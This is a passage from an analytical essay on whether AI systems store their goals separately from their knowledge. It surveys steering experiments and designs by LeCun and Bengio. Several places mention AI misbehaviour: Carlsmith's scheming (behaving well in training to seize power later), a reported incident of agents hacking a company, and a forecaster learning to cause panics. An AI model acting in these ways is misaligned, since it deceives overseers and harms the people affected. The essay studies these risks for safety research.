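Critics of the assumption point out that, because searching takes a lot of computation, a system might consider only ten plans, or a million, and the hardest part is coming up with good ones. If it learned to do that for its old goal, giving it a new one may only make it choose the least bad of the plans it produces for the old goal. A chess program, for example, rates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those ratings would lead to bad moves,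 and its stored endgames would be useless.

Supporters reply that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. Both sides are probably right about some systems. MuZero's learned model was reliable mainly for moves its policy already favoured, which supports the critics, but MuZero had only one objective in each game. A system that regularly sets itself new subgoals benefits more from a search it can redirect.

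Even if such a search exists, the system's concept of what people want may be too fuzzy to serve as a target, according to the essay. Someone also has to choose the right target.

Other safety methods would still work if the assumption were false. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. With even partial tools for reading activations, one debater could point out that the other's activity suggests it is thinking about making a pathogen. The judge can use this warning whether or not the system has a separate goal. This would also work with fused states, since an observer could detect a squirrel's alarm state without being able to separate its representation of the hawk from its urge to run. Such methods get gradually worse as the tools get worse, whereas retargeting fails altogether if the system has no separate goal to retarget.

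### A test in both directions

To test whether a model's goals are separate from its knowledge, a researcher would have to change each and check that the other stays the same. Suppose a travel-booking model is looking for the cheapest ticket. The train costs £40 and takes five hours, and the plane costs £90 and takes two. The researcher can edit the model's internal goal from cheapest to fastest, or edit its record of the plane's price from £90 to £30. If the goal and the record are separate, the model should choose as follows:

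| | Plane recorded as £90 | Plane recorded as £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: cheapest | Train | Plane |
| Goal: fastest | Plane | Plane |

The choices alone are not enough, because three of the four are the same. After the change of goal, the model should book the plane but still report that it costs £90, and still predict correctly what would happen if it booked the train. After the change of price, it should book the plane and report that it costs £30. If someone then offers a nine-hour bus for £20, it should take the bus, because it is still looking for the cheapest ticket.

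If changing the goal also changed the reported price, the model might have fused the two, or the edit might have been too imprecise to change only the goal. In the earlier example of two brain cells, the sum of their firing rates indicated the movement and the difference indicated the juice. Raising only cell A's rate by 10 changes both by 10. Raising A by 10 and lowering B by 10 changes the difference by 20 and leaves the sum alone. Somebody who tried only the first edit would wrongly conclude that movement and juice were inseparable. Changing one thing without the other is therefore good evidence that they are separate, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that they are fused.

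Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the results on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random changes to the activations moved the scores by only about 0.007. Two behaviours could also affect each other in opposite ways. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

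However, a single pattern explained about 64 percent of the variation, and it was largely a trade-off between long, detailed answers and short ones. This pattern links one style of behaviour to another. A model could start giving much longer answers without any change in its knowledge of train fares, so these side effects are not evidence that its goals and knowledge are fused.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares dispositions with knowledge more directly. Steering gave models a personality trait about as well as a prompt did (90.8 against 87.9). When models had to imitate a public figure such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4 and a prompt 89.1. Adding a direction seems to adjust a disposition the model already has but doesn't supply biographical facts. This suggests that models store dispositions and facts differently, though it is less informative about whether changing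 a disposition leaves facts unchanged.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) offers a way to run part of the test without examining the model's internals. The method infers a single degree of belief from a model's answers and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts, which it does well for highly capable models. The paper also proposes ways to measure how closely models follow the payoffs they are given. If the inferred belief stayed the same while the model's choices followed each new set of payoffs, the model would be keeping its belief separate from its goal, at least when the goal comes from the prompt.

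*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where simulated agents are going, using separate channels for their beliefs and desires. The researchers edited one channel and put a simulated agent into the same altered state. The model's new predictions were consistent with the agent's new behaviour. This is a good template for testing whether goals can be changed on their own, but ordinary language models are not designed with such channels.

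*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to trying both edits on parts that training produced. An attention head compares a *query*, which specifies the information to look for, with the *keys* of earlier tokens to determine which of their *values* to copy. After locating "goal heads" in a model, the researchers replaced either the queries, which is a bit like changing a goal, or the keys and values, which is a bit like changing the facts. They used these transplants to steer the model towards a chosen subgoal and to study how it selects the next one. Because a query may also depend on facts, the researchers would still have to test the model's factual knowledge after each change.

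The subgoals in that experiment belong to a task in progress, as the goal square did in the mazes. A tendency that comes from training, such as GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys, would be a harder case. A researcher would have to remove the attraction and check that the model still represented what keys are for, then restore the attraction, change the model's representation of the key's location, and see whether the model went to the new location.

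## Would greater capability force prediction and goals apart?

GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to go after useless keys may be a weakness of a fairly small model. A more capable one might ignore the key when a maze has no door. If capability generally has this effect, AI systems will rely less on fused states as they improve. But more capable minds also make bigger plans, which may tie predictions and goals more closely together.

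### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the work of intelligence into *prediction*, which is anticipating what will happen, and *steering*, which is bringing about particular outcomes. One difference between them is that predictions can be scored objectively.

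Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that the sky outside is blue. We could score its forecast by the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true, or by the natural logarithm of that probability. If the sky really is blue 80 percent of the time, these are the average scores:

| Reported chance of blue | Average score by probability | Average score by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
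| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The forecaster does best under the first score by claiming to be certain, and under the logarithmic score by reporting what it believes. AI developers use a score of the second kind to train models to predict. Forecasters with the same information therefore tend to agree more as they improve, whatever methods they use. Steering has no such score, because two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides.

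Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a value. (The original theorem takes the probabilities as given, but later ones derive them from the agent's choices.) In Aesop's fable, for example, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit that can jump higher offers to fetch them for almost nothing. If the fox refuses, it either wasted energy by jumping or is missing out on grapes it wants. It would do better if its failure to reach the grapes didn't affect its belief about how they taste.

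This is a good reason to expect capable minds to behave as if they kept beliefs and desires apart, but a much weaker reason to expect separate parts inside them, since a huge store of ready-made responses could produce the same choices. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves deny that real AI systems have cleanly separated modules for prediction and steering. They add that good prediction requires steering. For example, a physicist who wants to predict how a new material behaves has to design an experiment and change the plan if the magnets turn out to be too weak.

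If every state in a mind both describes the world and directs action, correcting what a state represents would also change what it makes the mind do. Training such a mind for accuracy could therefore shift its goals, though not necessarily towards better ones.

### Is the mixing in brains just bad design?

Someone could accept that brains mix prediction with planning and still regard the two as distinct kinds of work. On this view, evolution happened to reuse some predictive machinery to send control signals, much as it turned superoxide, a reactive by-product of metabolism, into a chemical signal. The mixing would then be an accident of animal brains, and active inference would be wrong to treat it as a principle of intelligence.

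Like evolution, neural network training improves whatever is already there in small steps. If reuse explains why brains mix prediction and goals, we should expect some mixing in trained networks too. Millidge's argument about the demands of computation also applies to any mind with limited resources, whatever produced it.

Mixing predictions with goals can do harm, though, so a capable mind would have a reason to reduce it. A founder who can't bear to think about her company failing may never imagine the next few months without a new investor. She then treats that future as unlikely only because she hasn't imagined it, and she has no plan when the investor pulls out. One proposed remedy is to imagine possible futures impartially, including the bad ones, and to decide only what to do now, leaving later decisions to a future self who will know more.

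The evidence for this remedy is informal observation of people. Nobody can follow it completely, because there are too many futures to imagine and which ones a person examines depends on what matters to her. But she can avoid treating a future she has neglected as an unlikely one. To do so, she needs to distinguish what she has examined from what she believes, but her goals can still influence her thinking.

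### Could habits merge into a planner?

*Value Formation* (Thane Ruthenis, 2022) describes how training might separate goals from knowledge. The agent in this simple model starts with *heuristics*, each of which recommends an action in response to some feature of the situation. A heuristic depends on the fact that the action tends to bring reward in that situation, but the agent can't use this fact for anything else. This makes the heuristic a fused state, or very close to one.

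At first, each heuristic has its own knowledge. One learns what cats look like and another learns what mice look like. But mice are less likely to be nearby when a cat is. Suppose a rustle in the grass is a mouse half the time, but only one time in ten when a cat is around. A mouse-hunting heuristic that can't use the cat detector will pounce just as often when there is a cat, and usually find nothing. The agent predicts better if its heuristics can use each other's information, so training favours a shared world model.

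If the surroundings are too varied for fixed habits, training also produces a general search that uses the world model to find actions that reach a given target. Ruthenis argues that training won't simply point this search at reward, because that would bypass the heuristics and lose everything they contain, and training makes only changes that help immediately. The heuristics therefore control the search at first. Pain can set its target, fear can exclude certain plans, and a flinch can override the action it selects.

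The search gradually identifies what each heuristic tends to achieve, partly by simulating situations and recording how the heuristic responds. The results go into the world model, where the agent can use them for other purposes. The search also combines the heuristics' aims into broader ones. A man who grew up rich might like expensive cars and silk pillows, conclude that he really values status, and happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. Ruthenis expects this merging because an agent with many separate aims undermines its own efforts, takes longer to decide, and has little guidance when familiar cues are missing.

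The argument for pooling facts is convincing, and it fits the evidence that the rats used one map to reach a different feeding place each day. The later steps are much more speculative because no experiment supports them. Even in the model, they can stall. Some heuristics interfere with the merging, as when someone refuses to follow any train of thought that would turn her against her friends. Aims with nothing in common, such as a taste for a certain fruit and an opinion about commas, may never merge.

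The result can also depend on the order of events. Someone who reads about spiders for years before she lives among them may decide she likes spiders, but only from a distance. If she had lived among them from the start, she might have decided they are interesting but frightening. So even if greater capability separates an agent's goals from its habits, the goals may still reflect which habits it examined first.

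An agent that pools all its facts could still keep its heuristics for when it has no time to search, as practised people seem to do.

### Planning around an unfinished plan

An agent with three hypotheses and a handful of actions can easily keep prediction and planning apart by predicting the result of each action and then choosing one. A person writing an essay can't do this because there are far too many possible essays to consider one by one. They have to plan in pieces, deciding things like who the essay is for and whether to include a proof.

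Suppose the finished essay would have these values for her:

| | With the proof | Without the proof |
|---|---|---|
| For experts | 10 | 2 |
| For beginners | 0 | 6 |

To choose her readers, she needs to predict whether the essay will include the proof. If she puts the chance at 20 percent, writing for experts is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and writing for beginners is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. She writes for beginners, and then leaves out the proof because they couldn't follow it. Her prediction has come true, but the essay is worth 6 instead of 10. If she had put the chance at 50 percent, writing for experts would have been worth 6 and writing for beginners 3, and she would have written the better essay.

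Her prediction about the proof therefore helped make the plan. She could have avoided the problem by comparing all four combinations, but an essay with 30 such choices has more than a billion combinations. A more capable mind can compare more of them, but its choices also become more complicated and therefore harder to predict.

Planning over time has the same difficulty. A programmer starting a project has to decide whether to rebuild its foundations or quickly improve a rough version. The right choice depends on how ambitious the project will be, which she can't know until she has done some of the work.

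This is probably the best reason to doubt that capability will fully separate prediction from planning, because it depends on the size of the task rather than on any quirk of the brain. But it applies only to predictions about the agent's own choices and whatever depends on them. Experts like proofs regardless of what the woman decides to write, so she can know this as an ordinary fact. Her guess about the proof is closer to an intention to catch the nine o'clock train, which is both a plan and a forecast. It differs from the chick's response to the hen's food call because she can also use it to estimate the essay's length or to warn her editor.

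That could still matter a lot, because the more an agent can do, the more of the future depends on its own choices. A very capable agent's world model might therefore be largely about what it is going to do.

### Are goals and world models the same type of thing?

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function can score every possible world, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. Ngo calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together, but be unable to say how much worse another cathedral would be. She can still move towards her ideal, as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side.

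Steering straight towards a goal works best when an agent is already close to it. A student who wants to run a large company can't do that yet, so she first has to choose between careers. Ngo suggests that she might make even this choice by steering, keeping her life consistent with an identity such as "I'm successful".

Goals and facts can be represented in the same way and still be changed separately. If a robot's goal is a picture like the ones from its camera, an operator can replace the goal picture. But a detailed goal often contains knowledge. If an architect learns that the vault she is planning would collapse, she has to change her goal as well as her beliefs about stone. Correcting the beliefs of a mind like hers might therefore change its goals too, even if the two were stored separately.

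A comment on *On Goal-Models* discusses a fairly literal implementation of this idea, the *decision transformer*, which learns to predict records of behaviour, such as games. To use it as an agent, someone specifies that the player eventually wins and has the network predict the player's next move. This works fairly well without a utility function, but the network doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win.

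Predicting what a winner probably did is a different task from choosing what would help to win. Suppose that in 100 recorded games, players open cautiously in 90 and win 45 of those, and open boldly in 10 and win 9 of those. Cautious openings account for 45 of the 54 wins, so if the network predicts that the player will win, it will open cautiously five times out of six, even though the bold opening is much better.

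### When wishes corrupt beliefs

The same difficulty arises for a related proposal, which treats an agent as a web of beliefs, each consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with the whole web. An action is a belief that makes itself true. For example, a runner trains this month because she believes she will. The simplest way to add a goal, borrowed from active inference, is to fix a belief at a higher probability than the evidence supports.

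Suppose the runner has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. If *t* is the probability that she trains, then:

chance of winning = 0.36 × *t* + 0.04 × (1 − *t*)

She starts with *t* at 0.25, so her chance of winning is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12. To give her the goal of winning, we fix that chance at a higher value and change *t* until the web is consistent again.

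| Chance of winning, fixed at | Probability of training needed |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.40 | none is high enough |

Fixing the chance of winning at 0.28 raises the probability of training to 0.75. That helps, but if she wants to win and has no reason not to train, she should just train. The 0.75 doesn't depend on how much she wants to win. We would get the same number by calculating, as a decision transformer does, how often she trains when she wins (0.09 ÷ 0.12).

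The second problem is more serious. Even if she is certain to train, her chance of winning is only 0.36. If we fix her estimate of that chance at 0.40, she can make her beliefs consistent only by changing one that should depend on evidence, for example by overestimating how much training helps. She is then wrong about running because she wants to win, and the error can spread to her other beliefs.

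The proposed remedy replaces goals fixed at particular probabilities with a weak *drive* that pushes an athlete's belief that she will win upwards, while evidence holds her factual beliefs in place. Results from past races constrain her belief about how much training helps. Nothing similar constrains her belief that she will train, because whatever she settles on will come true, so even a weak push can move that belief all the way to 1.

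A simple calculation shows why the drive should be weak. Suppose evidence resists a change in belief like a spring, so that the belief shifts by the strength of the drive divided by the strength of the evidence. Once the runner is certain to train, she believes her chance of winning is 0.36 plus this shift. She trains whether the evidence is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as strong as the drive, but she believes her chance is 0.46 in the first case, 0.37 in the second and 0.361 in the third.

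As the drive weakens, her wishes still determine what she does but affect her beliefs about races less and less. In the limit, they don't affect those beliefs at all, and we might be able to work out a utility function from her choices. So although the theory starts by treating goals as beliefs, it ends up distinguishing them, at least for a perfectly rational agent. Real minds would fall short of this to different degrees.

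But even if the drive were weak, her belief that she will train would still both describe the month ahead and make her train. People seem to have some beliefs like this. A man who has given up drinking may come to see himself as a sober person and celebrate every anniversary, and expecting to stay sober helps him stay sober. It also isn't clear that weak drives would lead a mind to the best arrangement of its beliefs. It might settle on one that is only consistent, like the essay for beginners.

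### Clean and messy goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways in which an AI system could pursue goals. *Clean* goal-directedness resembles a split design, with the goal in a kind of slot. In *messy* goal-directedness, the system's behaviour emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and tastes, and its goals are hard to distinguish from its beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith treats the difference as a matter of degree and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. For example, someone can work out how to do an unfamiliar task on her first attempt, but also take a cookie as she passes the jar without having decided to.

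Greater capability can push a mind towards separating prediction from goals or away from it, because unfamiliar tasks favour explicit reasoning and familiar ones favour fast heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail when trading cryptocurrencies. Carlsmith thinks that even somewhat superhuman AI systems will plausibly remain partly messy, because every mind has limited resources and experience.

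Messiness can make it harder to replace one goal with another. Suppose Bob and Fred have similar intelligence and strength and both apply to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys doing the job efficiently. Bob will probably do it worse, however hard he tries, because he handles the animals more gently and his distress distracts him. His compassion affects what he notices and how he moves as well as what he wants. If an AI system were like Bob, it could perform badly when engineers gave it a new goal.

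A system that mixes prediction with goals can still be dangerous. People tend to mix the two, and many of them make long-term plans to gain power. A system could do the same without a separately stored goal, provided it adapts its behaviour well enough to keep getting closer to a particular outcome.

However, Carlsmith suggests that messiness might make one danger less likely. In *scheming*, an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. Its good behaviour can't consist only of fixed habits, because it has to depend on a calculation and stop when a better opportunity arises. Training might also have to change a messy system in many places to make it a schemer, whereas in a clean system it could alter the contents of a slot.

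### LeCun's separate cost module

Engineers can also try to build the separation in from the start. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a design of this kind while he was at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the present state of the world.
- The *world model* fills in missing information and predicts what would follow from possible actions.
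- The *cost module* measures how bad a situation is for the agent.
- The *actor* looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- *Short-term memory* keeps track of present and predicted situations and their costs.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule, and training can't change it. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

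This is close to a split design, but the modules still depend on one another. The configurator makes perception extract what is relevant to the task, so the goal affects what the system detects. The critic learns from the intrinsic cost, so anyone who replaced that cost would also have to retrain the critic. The intrinsic cost may also have to take as input the world model's internal representation of a situation, and that representation can change as the world model learns. A cost that once responded to injured people could then start responding to something else without anyone editing it.

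*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a more basic objection. LeCun has presented the design as a path to controllable, kind and empathetic AI. According to the critique, it could lead there only if somebody solves a hard technical problem about the intrinsic cost, because giving goals a separate place doesn't settle which goals to put there.

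LeCun has kept to the general idea. His slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), show a planner with a task objective and separate *guardrail* objectives that apply safety constraints to a plan's predicted steps. He recommends using reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, and then only to adjust the world model or the critic. He also says that agents based on language models go straight from situations to actions and can't predict the results. That seems too strong, given the proof by Richens and colleagues that sufficiently general agents must have learned what their actions do.

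LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing systems of this kind. IBM reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion. The design is still at an early stage. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed that current models remain brittle.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blames leaky test environments for recent incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun says the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. If he is right, a separate objective alone would not have prevented the incidents, because the agents were already pursuing the goal they had been given.

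### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI system that has knowledge but no goals. *The Scientist AI*, a 2026 overview he co-wrote with Fornasiere, Richardson and others, argues that understanding can be separated from any preference about what happens. It says that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

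*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, plans to do this. The training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true". If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system should explain why they write it instead of adopting their belief. It should likewise treat the goals people express as facts about those people to be explained.

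The second feature, *consequence invariance*, means that training never rewards the system for the real-world effects of its predictions. Scoring predictions by their logarithm is not enough for this. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and customers act on the forecast. If it announces a 99 percent chance of failure, the customers panic and the bank fails 99 percent of the time, which gives an average score of −0.06. If it announces 50 percent, the bank fails half the time and the average score is −0.69. Both forecasts give the correct probability, but a system trained on these scores would learn to cause panics, because a panic makes the outcome easier to predict.

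LawZero also presents a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many questions, and training doesn't push it to do so. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes or larger agents that include the predictor.

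Yudkowsky and Soares would object that good prediction itself takes planning, including choosing what to think about next. LawZero answers this by dividing the work. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles actions such as searches, and a guardrail withholds answers that seem too risky. Within the Scientist AI, a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator evaluates them. This is a reasonable way to keep the estimator free of goals, but the generator still has to select ideas worth proposing, and if it does this very well, it might be steering a good deal.

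LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and in July 2026 it announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale. In an April interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the design would be that sound in practice and worry it will arrive too late to matter.

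A predictor with no goals can also become part of an agent in a much simpler way. Someone could ask it what a successful thief would do next and write a program that carries out each answer. The whole system would steal, even though the predictor would still only be describing what a thief would do.
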